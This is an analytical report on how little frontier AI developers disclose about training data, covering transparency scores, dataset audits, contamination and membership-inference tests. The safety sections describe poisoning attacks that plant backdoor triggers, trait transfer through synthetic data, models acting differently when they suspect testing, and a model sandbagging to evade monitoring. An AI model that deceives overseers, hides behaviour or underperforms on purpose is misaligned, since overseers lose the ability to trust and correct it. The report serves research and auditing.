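Non-profit developers can disclose even more. The index excludes them, so the Allen Institute for AI has no score, but its Olmo 3, whose data and recipe are both public, would probably earn most of the 20 points for data. The developers of Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, used public datasets and ran no crawler of their own. Both projects show that developers can record data composition precisely, so a frontier company that omits it has decided either not to publish it or not to keep the records. They don't show that every developer could publish its corpus, because some of their openness follows from their choice of sources. A developer with no licensing contracts or customer conversations has no confidential material of that kind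 to protect.

### Did disclosure fall in 2025?

The average score in the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The 2025 drop may not mean that companies disclosed less, because the team also changed the companies, the indicators and the way it collected information, and each change could lower the average by itself. Still, the drop is the standard evidence that AI companies are growing more secretive. The index's home page leads with it, and Stanford HAI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline in 2025 after an improvement the year before, probably based on the same scores.

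The change in which companies were scored is the easiest factor to separate out. The team scored 14 companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine were in both editions. The scores of those nine can be used to divide the fall into three steps.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine in both editions, in 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

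Only the middle step, of five or six points, comes from a change in the same companies' scores. The rest of the 17-point fall, about two-thirds of it, comes from changes in which companies were in the sample. The five companies that left had averaged a little over 60, and included the 2024 leader, which scored 85. The four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged about 22.

The scores also depend on how the team gathered information. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the index. In 2025 the team asked 23 companies for reports and seven agreed, so it compiled reports on six others (Anthropic, Mistral and the four newcomers) from public sources. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25. Part of that gap arises because a company can include facts in its own report that no outsider could find. Another part may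 arise because companies that are reluctant to disclose also decline to write reports. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 of those six points, against 3.5 for the others, so some of the gap seems to reflect reluctance to disclose.

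Seven companies were in both editions and wrote their own reports both times. Their average score fell by only one or two points, because large gains by two companies nearly offset losses by the other five. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, gained 16. Meta lost 29, OpenAI lost 14, and Amazon, Google and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, each lost fewer than ten.

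The indicators also became harder. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team had modified, split or merged the other 36. The team deliberately raised the standard where companies had been able to earn points with empty statements. A company could once earn a point by describing a language model's capabilities as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Because the test is harder, a lower score doesn't prove that a company disclosed less. Higher scores are also hard to interpret, because the team gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025. IBM copied their format in almost every reply, so part of its gain may come from knowing what the scorers wanted.

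The better evidence of a decline comes from the few indicators that the index left unchanged. AI21 Labs stated in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI, which had named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power, no longer named a supplier. Meta reported the type of chip it used but no longer the number. These are real losses, but they are few, and only the first concerns data. Companies had little information about training data left to withdraw, because the index had also found them opaque on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

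The scores therefore show that several large developers, above all Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, became less open between 2024 and 2025, but the industry as a whole probably changed much less than the headline 17-point drop implies. In their 2026 system cards, which the index has not yet covered, Anthropic and OpenAI both named fewer sources. Google had begun to name more before then.

The 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's home page in early December 2026. Data scores could rise in the next edition even though the cards have become shorter, because the index counts any public document. Wan and colleagues aligned its data indicators with the EU's template for public summaries, and they expect those summaries to raise scores from 2026 onwards.

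## Which audit questions become unanswerable when categories are merged?

An auditor reads a system card to work out which of the possible training sets the developer used. True statements in the card narrow the possibilities. When Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude Opus 4.6 partly on data from users who opted in, readers could rule out every training set that contained no user data. Auditors can answer a question about the data only if the answer is the same for every remaining training set. If only some of those sets contain a certain novel, auditors can't tell from the card whether Anthropic used it.

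Readers can answer a question from a disclosure when the answer is the same for every corpus that fits the disclosure. If the developer replaces two categories with a broader one that covers both, every corpus that fit the old wording still fits the new wording, and usually many others do too. Merging categories therefore never makes an unanswerable question answerable, and it makes an answerable question unanswerable whenever the answer is different for one of the added corpora.

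Merging categories can quickly increase the number of source combinations that fit a disclosure. Anthropic's older list named third parties, paid workers and users as suppliers of non-public data, so it fits only the combination in which Anthropic used all three. If "private datasets" in the newer list can mean data from any of these suppliers, that list fits seven combinations, because Anthropic could have used any one, any two or all three.

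This reasoning assumes that the developer is truthful, and it depends on whether readers treat the list as complete. A reader who treats the newer list as complete and doesn't think of chats as a dataset would conclude that Anthropic trained on no conversations. Given the entries in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, that is probably wrong for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's edit merged categories, but it also added one for synthetic data from other models. The new category rules out corpora that the older list allowed, so readers can answer one more question, although the merger left others unanswerable.

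### Three corpora that fit one sentence

Larkfield, the invented company, might have built any of the three corpora below. Each holds 10 trillion tokens, and all the numbers are invented.

| Source | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and public datasets | 94% | 50% | 94% |
| Purchased books | 3% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Answers written by paid nurses | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
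| Users' conversations | 0% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic text from Larkfield's older model | 3% | 20% | 3% |

Larkfield could truthfully describe all three corpora using the categories in Anthropic's newer list: public web content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A reader couldn't tell from that description whether the web supplied nearly all of the text or only half of it. A nurse who once described a difficult case to Larkfield's assistant also couldn't tell whether the company had trained on no conversations, as in corpus A, or on 900 billion tokens of them, as in corpus B.

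Larkfield could not honestly use the five-source wording for corpus A, because it would be claiming to have used both paid nurses' answers and users' conversations. The nurse would learn from this wording that the company had trained on conversations, so she could tell corpus C from A, even though the two are almost the same. She still couldn't tell C from B, which is very different and contains 90 times as many tokens of conversation.

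An author would learn little about the books from either list. "Non-public data from third parties" fits an archive that Larkfield licensed from a publisher who pays authors for each title. It would probably also fit a warehouse of second-hand textbooks that Larkfield bought and scanned without asking anyone. The author also couldn't tell whether the titles were nursing manuals or thrillers.

### What readers can answer from each list

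The next table applies the same test to questions that users, rightsholders and researchers might ask about a Claude model. It covers only the older and newer versions of the sentence that lists the sources.

| Question | Least detail that answers it | In the older list? | In the newer list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on users' conversations? | A category for user data | Yes | No |
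| Did paid contractors supply any of the data? | A category for their work | Yes | No |
| Did other organisations supply non-public data? | A category that mentions third parties | Yes | No |
| How recent are the web pages? | An end date for the web data | Yes | No |
| Did AI models write any of the data? | A category for synthetic data | Unclear | Yes |
| How much came from each source? | Sizes or shares | No | No |
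| Did the developer use a given website? | A searchable list of sites | No | No |
| Did it use a given book? | A list of titles, or a named dataset whose contents are public | No | No |
| On what terms did it get the data? | Licences and provenance for each source | No | No |
| Did filtering remove personal or illegal material? | Results of a search through what was left | No | No |
| Which languages dominate? | The share of tokens in each language | No | No |

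In 2026, readers lost the answers to four questions and gained the answer to one. Three were lost because categories were merged, and the fourth because a date was deleted. Anthropic's earlier versions of this sentence didn't include the information in the last six rows either, so restoring the older wording would not help anyone who wants to know about a website, a book or a language.

Other documents can fill some of the gaps by ruling out corpora that would fit one document alone. Anthropic's Hub entries settle the first question for Opus 5.5 but not for Sonnet 5.5, because the phrase "may also include" fits whether or not the corpus contains user data. The paragraph on crowd workers in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card only partly answers the question about contractors.

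The row on books requires more than a dataset's name because a name does not show which books the dataset contains. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's data mix in much more detail than any frontier developer gives now. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) lists the shares: 60% from filtered Common Crawl, 22% from a second web collection, 3% from Wikipedia, and 8% each from two collections named Books1 and Books2. An author could learn from this that books made up about a sixth of the mix, but not whether their own book was included, because OpenAI did not publish the titles.

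### What auditors found when they could open the data

The row on filtering is the most demanding, because a developer can describe its filters accurately and still be wrong about what they caught. That happened with LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, which the non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the links for images of child sexual abuse and published its method.

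In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking a public image dataset for child sexual abuse material. Another researcher had tipped him off after seeing suspicious keywords in its captions, according to Fortune (2023). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. Some types of fingerprint match only identical files, while others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match similar pictures. He then looked for images that closely resembled the matches and ran classifiers to find new abuse images. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the matches to child-protection bodies in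 the United States and Canada, and the Canadian body confirmed them where it could.

The search covered more than 32 million entries, just over half a percent of the dataset. It found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the researchers thought the confirmed figure was probably "a significant undercount".

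LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) describes checking every entry against 16.2 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection groups, and against Thiel's own. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and argues that this refutes claims of many thousands. The bound is reasonable for images already on the lists but weaker for the dataset as a whole, because LAION's fingerprints matched only exact copies of a file and Thiel had found images that were on no list until outside bodies verified them.

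Other people could then look for different problems. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent LAION a list of 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, though none was illegal. LAION confirmed only some of the links but removed them all.

The audit had consequences for models as well as for the dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway withdrew an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had singled out as the most popular model for making explicit images. How far the abuse images had shaped that model is uncertain. Thiel's report cautioned that a model could combine what it had learned about children and about sex without having seen any. But outsiders could raise the question only because they knew which dataset the developers had used. If the developers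 had written "public datasets", as Anthropic now does, Thiel's findings would have applied to LAION-5B and to no model in particular. (Anthropic does name one large public dataset elsewhere. Its EU summary for Opus 5 lists Common Crawl.)

Open data also has a drawback here, because anyone who had downloaded the images from the full list probably possessed illegal material, and LAION could not recall the copies. LAION also complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or longer, and that this delayed the removal.

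#### C4 and the effects of a word list

C4 is a text corpus of 156 billion tokens from 365 million web pages, which Google made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google published the scripts for making C4 but not the corpus, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran the scripts, posted the result for anyone to download, and examined it.

C4's largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many were probably machine-translated. In a random sample of pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, despite having tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where a page's author lives. Dodge and colleagues also found test material used to score language models. For one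 set of summarisation tests, almost a quarter of the reference answers were in the corpus word for word.

The most useful finding for auditors concerns Google's filter, which dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The filtering rule was public too, which is more than any frontier developer now offers, but its effect was not obvious from the rule or the list. Dodge and colleagues made a second version of the corpus without the filter and compared the two. In a sample of 100,000 dropped pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The filter had removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets and will have mislabelled some web pages, but only very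 large errors would produce a gap that wide.

Checking whether a given site is in the data takes only a search box. In 2023 The Washington Post analysed the contents of 15 million websites in C4 and published a tool for looking them up (quoted in beSpacific). The software developer Simon Willison found that his own site ranked number 106,649 and had supplied 189,767 tokens, about 0.0001% of the total (Willison, 2023). Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, noted that the list also included b-ok.org, a source of pirated e-books until the US Justice Department seized it. A site's owner or an author could not find out anything comparable about Claude from either version of Anthropic's list.

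#### Books3

Books3 was a collection of plain text from almost 200,000 pirated books, and it became part of a larger public corpus called the Pile. It had no usable catalogue, so it was hard to tell which books it contained. Alex Reisner, writing in The Atlantic in 2023, extracted the ISBNs (the identification numbers printed in books) from the text and looked them up, which gave him titles and authors for about 183,000 books. The Atlantic then made the list searchable, which let authors check it for their names.

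The names Books1, Books2 and Books3 are equally uninformative. Authors got an answer about Books3 because an outsider could open the dataset and because Meta had named it in its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model.

#### The Data Provenance Initiative

It is harder still to establish whether a developer had the right to use its data, even when everything is public. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, has tried to do this at scale. In its first audit, in 2023, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 fine-tuning text datasets back to their creators and read the original licences. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the licences they did list were wrong more than half the time.

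The group's later work shows that the problem extends to whole corpora. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined the rules of 14,000 web domains that appear in C4 and two similar corpora. Within a year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off about 5% of the text in C4, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. A third audit, from December 2024, covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the material in the widely used datasets came from sources that forbid commercial use.

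The label "public datasets" is a weak assurance about licensing terms, because a developer can download a dataset under a permissive licence even if the people who wrote the text never agreed to one. To check whether they did, an auditor would need the dataset's name, its version and the date it was copied. Anthropic gives none of these in either list.

### Did the shorter list cost auditors much?

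For these audits, Thiel needed the links, Dodge and colleagues needed the text with and without a filter, and Reisner needed the books. None of them started from a list of source categories, and a sentence like Anthropic's older one would not have helped them. That older sentence had also done little for Anthropic's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. On this view, Anthropic replaced one sentence that supported almost no auditing with another, and critics are wrong to focus on the change.

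The objection mostly holds for researchers, but it is less convincing for people whose work or words might be in the data, because they first need a reason to ask. Someone who reads that Anthropic trained a model on "data from Claude users who have opted in" can check their settings, write to the company, or complain to a regulator if they never agreed. A contractor who reads that contractors' work went into a model can check what their contract allows. Neither would learn from the phrase "private datasets" that the model has anything to do with them.

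The best-known case of a disclosure leading to a lawsuit is Meta's. In July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Christopher Golden and Sarah Silverman sued the company over LLaMA. Their complaint relied on the paper in which Meta had named Books3 to say where the copies of their books came from. They lost on fair use in 2025, when the judge found that they had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The case only partly supports the argument for longer category lists, since Meta had named a dataset, which is more detail than Anthropic gave in either version. A writer who read "non-public data from third parties" might have suspected that their books were included, but would have had little evidence for it.

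Another advantage of specific statements is that they can be proven false. Anthropic had something to correct about the ARC-AGI puzzles only because its first account was so specific. If a former employee revealed that Anthropic had used no contractors' work in some model, that would contradict a card with the older wording but not one with the newer wording, because "public and private datasets" can also describe a corpus without contractors' work. An auditor with confidential access would have the same problem, because the card would contain little to check the records against.

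The loss is therefore small in quantity and mainly affects users and contractors. It would also be easy to reverse. The three categories that were merged into "private datasets" took up fewer than 40 words in February 2026, and they revealed no dataset, supplier or quantity that a competitor could use.

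## Which safety claims rest on training data that outsiders cannot see?

Developers now cite training data to explain why their models are safe, or at least safer than they might have been. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to its pre-training data, but it also improved the grading in reinforcement learning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The evidence for better alignment comes from behavioural tests. In one, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is decent evidence of an improvement, but OpenAI changed the data and the grading together, so the result can't show how much the data contributed.

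Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill at hacking probably comes from general improvement. Given known flaws in an old version of Firefox, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's narrow statement may well be true, but it leaves open how much writing about security was in the web data, and whether Mythos 5, which produced 221 exploits on the same test, was among the "other models" that generated synthetic data for Opus 5.

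Moonshot, a Chinese developer, found that a model can learn to hack from data that nobody chose for that purpose. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company's new model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in its general mid-training data (used between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks mixed in with the others in reinforcement learning. Because it planned to let anyone download the model, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

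Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Removing some of the data therefore doubled the failure rate and made the model less dangerous than it would have been. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released version is still much more dangerous than K3.

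Moonshot's claim is the easiest of the three to assess because the company published a comparison with and without the change. But it disclosed little about the data itself. NVIDIA notes on its K3 page that Moonshot's model card does not name the pre-training datasets.

| Claim | What outsiders can test | What they would also need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a change in pre-training data helped to align Astra | How Astra behaves | A description of the change, and results for a model without it |
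| Anthropic: Opus 5 had no specific training in cyber tasks | How well Opus 5 finds and exploits flaws | A definition of a cyber task, the amount of security material at each stage, and the names of the models behind the synthetic data |
| Moonshot: removing security data lowered Kimi's hacking score | How well the released model does on similar tests | The rule for removal, the amount removed, and access to the version trained on everything |

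### What happens when researchers change only the data

These gaps would matter little if a model's safety depended mainly on later training. Researchers have tested whether it does by building models that differ only in their training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a pre-training corpus. They compiled a list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter dropped every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A less strict version, used for the last stage of training, kept the flagged documents that a classifier labelled harmless. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

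The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when the team scored each possible answer separately, which kept the models from guessing by comparing the options. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also soon broke those added safeguards, but it did not restore the removed knowledge in the filtered models.

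A filtered model could still use hazardous information in its prompt, and the experiment's questions tested background knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. Even so, the result is a good reason to ask what Anthropic means by "classification". O'Brien and colleagues observe that several frontier developers mention removing harmful content from pre-training data, but none says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged whether the filter worked.

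Another experiment makes OpenAI's claim about Astra look plausible. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of the same size as O'Brien's and varied only the training text about AI. The first model trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth. The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own.

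The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The team wrote synthetic documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
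| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Post-training did not erase the benefit. After all four models received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI. These are small models answering two-option questions, and the team did not use the kinds of reinforcement learning that frontier developers rely on, so the size of the effect in a model like Astra is unknown.

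Tice and colleagues added only about 1% to the training data. A developer could do the same and truthfully report it as "synthetic data", or, like OpenAI, mention only "diverse datasets". Even a full list of the data would not have been enough to predict the outcome. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was *less* misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. A reader therefore needs to know both what the data contained and how models trained on different data compared in order to assess a claim like OpenAI's.

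### Traits that pass between models

The identity of the model that writes synthetic data may matter even when the text looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. In some cases the student then named cats as its favourite animal and made cat puns, although a person reading its training data would have found nothing about cats.

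Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. It appeared mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same base model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be weaker or absent when a developer trains all of a model's weights, as in pre-training. This is hard to check in OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not explain how its fine-tuning service works, so the 2026 paper studied open-weight models.

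Anthropic's phrase "synthetic data generated by other models" does not identify those models, which is what a reader most needs to know. If an earlier Claude model with the same base wrote the data, an unwanted trait might pass to the new model unnoticed. If an unrelated model wrote it, this risk is probably small, though ordinary copying of style and opinions is still possible. Naming the models can be brief, since Tice and colleagues need only part of one sentence to name all six that wrote their synthetic documents.

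### A few hundred documents

A list of sources and shares would also not reveal deliberate tampering. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, to give the model a hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison.

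*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests models) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to poison the models at every size tested, and the team saw the same pattern with fine-tuning data. The largest of these models is small by frontier standards, so the number may not carry over exactly to frontier models.

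If an attacker posted 250 messages of 400 tokens each on WardTalk, the invented nurses' forum, the messages would make up a hundred-millionth of Larkfield's 10-trillion-token corpus, so no published percentage would reveal them. A provenance record of which edition of the archive each developer used, and when it was copied, would be more useful. If someone later discovered the planted posts, the record would show which models to investigate, as the dataset's name did with LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion.

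Naming sources can show an attacker where to plant documents. The added risk is slight for Common Crawl or Wikipedia, since an attacker would assume that every developer uses them. It is more serious for a small site that anyone can edit and few people check. A developer has a fair argument for withholding the names of such sites from the public, but that argument does not justify withholding broad categories of sources.

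### Test answers in the training data

Training data also affects how much anyone can learn from a test, because a model can score well from memory if the questions and answers were in the corpus. This is called contamination, and Anthropic has disclosed more about it than about any other aspect of its training data.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic described three filters. The first removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. The second compared sequences of 20 tokens and removed documents in which more than 40% overlapped with a test. The third looked for canary strings, unusual markers that test creators add so that developers can find and exclude the test.

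The filters failed to remove some rephrased questions and their solutions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. In an example Anthropic printed, the model's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671, but it gave the correct final answer, 237. Anthropic reported a score of 92.77% on the competition without tools and warned that contamination may have inflated it.

Anthropic's correction to its ARC-AGI-1 results involves the same problem. The card's original chart showed scores on the public test puzzles, although Anthropic had included public test puzzles in training. Anthropic replaced the chart with results from the semi-private set, on which the ARC Prize Foundation measured a score of 80.0%. The original chart seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that all the reported numbers came from the semi-private set. Without the correction, readers would have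 had no reason to doubt the chart.

In a separate section of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated how much contamination affected particular scores, starting with SWE-bench, a family of tests in which models repair open-source software. A Claude model compared each repair with the official one and estimated the probability that the repair had been memorised. Anthropic then dropped the suspicious problems, which made up between 8% and 15% of each test at its main setting. Mythos Preview had led Opus 4.6 by roughly 10 to 24 percentage points, and dropping these problems narrowed its lead by at most 3.5 points. Opus 4.6 did worse on the suspicious problems than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems.

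Anthropic handled three other tests in different ways:

- For CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, it found most of the questions and answers in its corpus. It rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed. Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions, so Anthropic kept the result.
- For MMMU-Pro, which uses images from exams and textbooks, it found a large fraction of the images in its training data and could not write fair substitutes. It left the score out.
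- For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it had the model answer without searching or reasoning first. The model got 24% right, or 15.1% counting only short responses, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. The published score was 86.9%.

Anthropic's discussion of MMMU-Pro contains more about the training corpus than the passage meant to describe it. Anthropic says the benchmark's images entered the corpus mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls, none of which appear in its list of sources. It also describes searching the whole pre-training mix for exact matches to distinctive answers. Finding out whether an author's book is in the data would take much the same kind of search, so the obstacle is probably not technical.

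Anthropic reported a score of 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and said that the contest, held on 21 and 22 March, took place after the model's training data ended. It doesn't give the end date in the training-data passage, so readers have to trust this statement. The statement is believable because Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of the model in February.

The contents list of the July card for Opus 5 no longer has a heading for contamination, though Anthropic still addresses the problem in places. It notes that the creators of one hacking test keep the questions private to avoid contamination, and it includes scores from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, held in July, after the model's May knowledge cutoff. New and private tests protect against contamination better than filters, which always miss something. But the card also reports results for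 SWE-bench, where Anthropic had found signs of memorisation in April, and a reader would want that analysis repeated for the new results. Two appendices list websites that Anthropic blocked during tests, which stops a model from looking up answers during the test but doesn't affect what it learned in training.

Safety tests can be contaminated too. Tice and colleagues wrote almost 3,000 documents about well-behaved AI for each question in their first set, so the fall from 45% to 9% could have come from learning the right answers. They could largely rule this out because the rate fell just as sharply on the questions without matching documents. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same check for Astra without knowing what was in the new pre-training data and how closely it resembled the alignment tests.

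### Is it enough to test the finished model?

Auditors who want to measure a model's dangerous abilities can mostly rely on testing it, without knowing its training data, because the harm comes from what the model does. The US standards agency NIST has published tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, NIST's own AI testing centre. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers needed no information about Moonshot's training data. UK AISI also tested an early version of Opus 5, which completed the same simulated attack in eight of ten attempts. That result is more informative to someone defending a company's network than Anthropic's assurance that it did not train the model for such attacks.

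Tests are much weaker at explaining a result, and the explanation affects what to expect next. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 scored poorly on hacking because Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Claude. Those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. A US official has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, but the explanation is speculative. If it is correct, K3's weakness came from a gap in its training data, which a developer can fill in its next model. K3.1 Pro went from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's own test, even after the company had removed security material.

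Testing also fails when the tester doesn't know what to look for. A poisoned model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger its attacker chose, and there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. *Deep Ignorance* shows a similar difficulty. Under ordinary questioning, models trained on filtered data looked about as safe as models with the best added safeguards, but when the researchers fine-tuned them, the added safeguards failed far sooner. An auditor who has the weights can repeat that experiment, but one who can only query the model has to rely on the developer's account of its filtering to judge how well the model would resist tampering.

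Some models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found elevated awareness of being tested in Opus 5, though it doubts that this changed its overall conclusions. OpenAI reports that Astra can deliberately underperform without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring. Training records would give auditors some evidence that the model cannot influence during testing, though they would not expose such behaviour directly.

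## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on without being told?

An auditor who cannot see the training records can still look for traces of a text in the model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Auditors can also look for evidence in website logs, open collections of web pages and court files.

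### How a membership test works

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The test relies on a model's tendency to respond differently to records it was trained on. The researchers tried it on classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets held hospital discharges, where merely appearing in the data reveals something private.

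With a language model, the auditor works in four steps:

1. Feed the text to the model and record the probability it gives each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If every token of a post on WardTalk, the invented nurses' forum, gets a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.20 it is 1.61. Training on a text usually lowers its loss.
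2. Correct for texts that are easy to predict anyway. "Wash your hands before and after seeing a patient" will have a low loss in any good model. The auditor can subtract the loss that a second model, the reference model, gives the same text, or divide the loss by the size of the text after compression.
3. Do the same for similar texts from outside the training data, and set a threshold that few of them pass, perhaps 1%.
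4. Flag every candidate text that passes the threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of training texts the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts it flags by mistake. Even a 1% false positive rate can make the result unreliable.

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 nursing posts, and the invented company Larkfield trained on 200 of them. The test flags 3.8% of the posts Larkfield used and 1% of the rest. About 8 flags are correct and 998 are wrong, so more than 99% of the flags are wrong. If Larkfield had used half of the posts, the same test would produce 1,900 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, and 79% of the flags would be correct.

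A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the 3.8% figure in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. When they cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, their test caught only 0.19% of the training texts. On the nursing posts, that would mean about 100 wrong flags and probably no correct ones.

### Do the tests work on language models?

In 2024, outsiders mostly could not find out what a model was trained on without being told. For *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues ran five tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public corpus, the Pile. They scored the tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text ranks above a random outside text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is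 perfect. No test scored above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues gave two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Developers typically train a model on an enormous corpus about once, so any single text leaves a faint trace. Texts outside the training set also share wording with texts in it. In Wikipedia articles held out of the Pile's training set, 32.5% of seven-word sequences, on average, also appeared in the training set.

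Earlier papers had reported much better results, but many had compared training text with unseen text that differed from it in other ways. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training data and text from after 2023 as data the model had not seen. A program can tell these apart by the events they mention. Das and colleagues showed the flaw by building simple classifiers that beat the published tests on several benchmarks without using the language model.

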